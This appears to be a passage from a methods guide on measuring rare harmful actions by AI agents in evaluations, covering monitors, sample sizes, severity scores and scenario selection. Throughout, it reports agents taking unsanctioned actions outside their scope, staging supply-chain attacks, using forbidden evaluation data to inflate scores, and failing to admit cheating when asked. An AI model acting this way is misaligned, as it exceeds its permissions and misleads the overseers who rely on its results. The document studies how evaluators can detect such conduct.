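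Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each of the ten runs with such actions involved only one of these models, Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Zero in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

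Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 percent for the overall rate, and a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both calculations overstate the evidence because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The institute traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

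The set-up also affected the rate. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. OpenAI also says that the prompt listed the networks in scope but that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore applies to these models under these instructions, with their cyber classifiers off, and may be very different in ordinary use.

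The discovery began when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then searched all the runs with automated tools and by hand. Neither a pass rate nor an efficiency measure led to the discovery.

### Rule-breaking that improves the score

Some harmful actions are hard to find because they make the result look better. In the repeated flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of the 312 runs in the main study broke the task's data rules. In five, the agent trained the program on a labelled evaluation file that it was supposed to use only for testing. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights being scored, although each prediction was supposed to be independent of the others.

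The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. Removing these runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the average scores of the six combinations of harness and model. Rule-breaking therefore matters most to a team that runs an agent several times and keeps the best result. A team that drew twenty runs at random from this study and kept the highest-scoring one would choose a rule-breaking program at least 36 percent of the time.

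A high score is not a reliable sign of rule-breaking either. One of the ten programs scored 0.7116, slightly below the agents' starting program. The researchers also tried flagging runs that scored much better on the evaluation file than on hidden data. This simple screen would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels.

Even 52 runs per combination were too few to compare the rates of rule-breaking reliably. The rates ranged from 0 of 52 to 5 of 52, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for these extremes, before correcting for having picked them out of six combinations.

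When an agent breaks a rule and passes, the evaluator must decide how to score the trial. Suppose that in the invented team's trials without the file, three of the 18 passes involved cheating. The pass rate is 90 percent (18 of 20) if the three count as passes, 75 percent (15 of 20) if they count as failures and 88 percent (15 of 17) if the team discards them. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have passed those trials without cheating about as often as it passed the rest. This is unlikely if agents cheat mainly on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

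METR (2026), which tests frontier models, faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
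| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

### Whether effort gives harmful actions away

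Harmful actions could make a trial longer or shorter. A supply-chain attack has several stages, so it adds tool calls. Training on a forbidden file may require only one edit and may save the agent the work of finding a legitimate improvement.

In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's data, the harness Hermes accounted for eight of the ten rule-breaking runs and also used the most input tokens, averaging more than 8 million per run compared with about 4 to 6 million for the other two harnesses. Each average covers all the runs for a combination of harness and model, so the averages don't show whether Hermes's rule-breaking runs were longer than its compliant ones. The pattern also did not hold in the follow-up study with a larger model, where Hermes and pi each produced 47 usable, compliant programs in 52 runs, although Hermes used about 27 percent more input tokens.

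Comparing averages is a poor way to find harmful trials, even if they are much longer than others. Suppose an instruction file causes a harmful action in 5 percent of trials, and these trials average 24 tool calls instead of the usual 12. The overall average rises by only 0.6 calls. With a standard deviation of 4 calls among trials of each kind, detecting that rise takes about 850 trials per condition. Reliably checking each trace would find at least one harmful action in 64 percent of twenty-trial tests.

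In this example, a single harmful trial would still stand out, because 24 calls is three standard deviations above the usual number. Evaluators can use the number of calls to decide which traces to read first. They should also read some traces of ordinary length, because an agent can do something harmful in one call.

Extra turns can also come from caution, because each request for permission adds a turn. In the ten scenarios with the most attacks, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The harness always sent the same automated reply, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement, and GPT-6 Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. Readers can't tell from the number of turns whether a request stopped an attack or came just before one.

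### Checking every trace

The most direct method is to search every trace for the harmful action. If a precise rule defines the action, a program can do much of the searching. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automated checks on every delivered program, one for each kind of violation, and reviewed the code behind every warning. They cleared seven warnings across the main and follow-up studies, including a borderline case in which an agent had trained a classifier to distinguish evaluation flights from training flights, then used it to weight the training data. The researchers counted that run as compliant because no evaluation label reached the training process.

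Automated rules find only the violations that someone thought to look for. A team can make some violations impossible so that it doesn't need to detect them, for example by letting the agent request a score without giving it the evaluation labels.

Evaluators often use a second language model to monitor for actions that are harder to define. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor that reads each trace from the institute's hacking tests and labels both individual actions and the whole trial. Cheating here means using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as attacking a system that isn't the target.

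The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates, from 475 runs per model, of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. At these rates, twenty runs of one model would have an 85 to 95 percent chance of including at least one attempt to cheat. Twenty runs per model would be of little use for ranking the models, since the highest and lowest rates correspond to about three cases and two. Detecting the difference between those rates would take about 640 runs per model.

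If a monitor misses some harmful trials, a test with no warnings gives a weaker upper bound on the rate of harm. When a fraction r of trials are harmful and the monitor catches 80 percent of them, it detects harm in only 0.8r of trials. After twenty trials with no warnings, the 95 percent upper bound on r is therefore 17.4 percent, instead of 13.9 percent with a perfect monitor. If 1 percent of trials are harmful, a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one takes about 373 trials instead of 299.

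False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor finds 90 percent of harmful trials and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Its warnings are correct 83 percent of the time if 10 percent of trials are harmful, but only 31 percent of the time if 1 percent are. A person therefore needs to review the warnings before anyone reports a rate of harmful trials.

Reading every trace by hand soon becomes impractical. At half a minute per tool call, the 299 trials needed to find a 1 percent event would take about 34 hours to read if they were as long as the team's. A monitor reduces this work, but the evaluator still has to read some unflagged traces to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. UK AISI tested its monitor on cases that people had already identified, and treats the monitor's cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some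 cases.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when the institute asked about it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A monitor therefore needs to examine the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

### Severity scores and precursors

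Evaluators can also record how serious each action was. Souly and colleagues divided the supply-chain attacks into five stages: researching an outside project, developing an attack locally, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering malicious code. Only the last three have effects outside the permitted scope. A trial in which the agent only researches a project is less serious than one in which it delivers malicious code, but a yes-or-no measure of completed attacks records both as no.

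Severity scores add no information when no trial contains a harmful action. If a harmful action occurs in 1 percent of trials, every severity score is zero in 82 percent of twenty-trial tests. The scores also add little when only a few trials are harmful. If four trials in each condition contain a harmful action, a rank test of severity is significant only if every harmful action in one condition is more severe than all those in the other.

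An average severity score depends on the scores assigned to each level of violation. If a minor violation scores 1 and a severe one scores 10, ten minor violations have the same total as one severe violation, and changing the severe score to 100 could reverse a comparison between agents. The evaluator should therefore report the number of trials at each level, and choose any scores before seeing the results.

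A precursor is an earlier step that is more common than the harm itself. If an agent plans an attack in 20 percent of trials and carries out 5 percent of those plans, it attacks in 1 percent of trials. Twenty trials would then have an 18 percent chance of including at least one attack and a 99 percent chance of including at least one plan.

Using the precursor as a measure of harm assumes that the share of plans that lead to attacks stays the same. Like any surrogate endpoint, it can mislead when a change affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. An instruction to get human approval before contacting outsiders could prevent every attack without reducing the number of plans. Twenty trials are too few to check this assumption well, because they would contain only about four plans.

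Precursors can also differ between models. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, so an evaluator might treat such requests as a warning sign. Looking for them would have found nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes attacked but never asked for permission. Some precursors are part of legitimate work. Researching the open-source software that a target uses is normal in a security test, so a high rate of such research doesn't by itself show that an agent is dangerous.

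### Scenarios that raise the event rate

Evaluators can make a rare action common enough to study by choosing situations where it is more likely. Souly and colleagues asked a language model to write 100 scenarios and told it what tends to lead to unsanctioned attacks. Most scenarios began with a summary of a long earlier session in which every attempt had failed, so the researchers could test what an agent does after hours of failure without running a long session each time.

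The researchers measured the effect of clearer instructions on the ten scenarios with the most out-of-scope behavior in early testing. They added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and completed attacks by GPT-6 Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With twenty runs per condition, the same rates would give about ten attacks against two, and a p-value of about 0.014. When attacks are this common, twenty runs per condition can detect a useful safety improvement.

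However, the rate no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose one task in a thousand resembles these ten scenarios and the agent never attacks in any other situation. A 52 percent attack rate in the scenarios then means about one attack in 1,900 tasks, and an evaluator would need about 5,800 randomly sampled tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the evaluator would need to know how often such situations arise, which a test of selected scenarios cannot measure.

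Selection can also bias comparisons between models. Souly and colleagues chose the ten scenarios because GPT-6 Astra often went out of scope in them, so the set may leave out situations in which another model would behave worse. They chose a separate set, which omits the summaries of earlier sessions, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol often went out of scope in it. They warn that results from this set are not comparable with the main results. A fairer comparison would use scenarios selected with a model that isn't being compared, or an equal number selected with each model that is.

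Selecting scenarios by their early results also inflates the set's event rate, because some scenarios qualify by luck. Rerunning the selected scenarios and counting only the new runs removes this bias. Keeping a broader set as well, as UK AISI did with its other 90 scenarios, shows how far the behavior extends beyond the worst cases. However, both sets grew out of past incidents, and the institute expects that finding new kinds of failure will require other methods.
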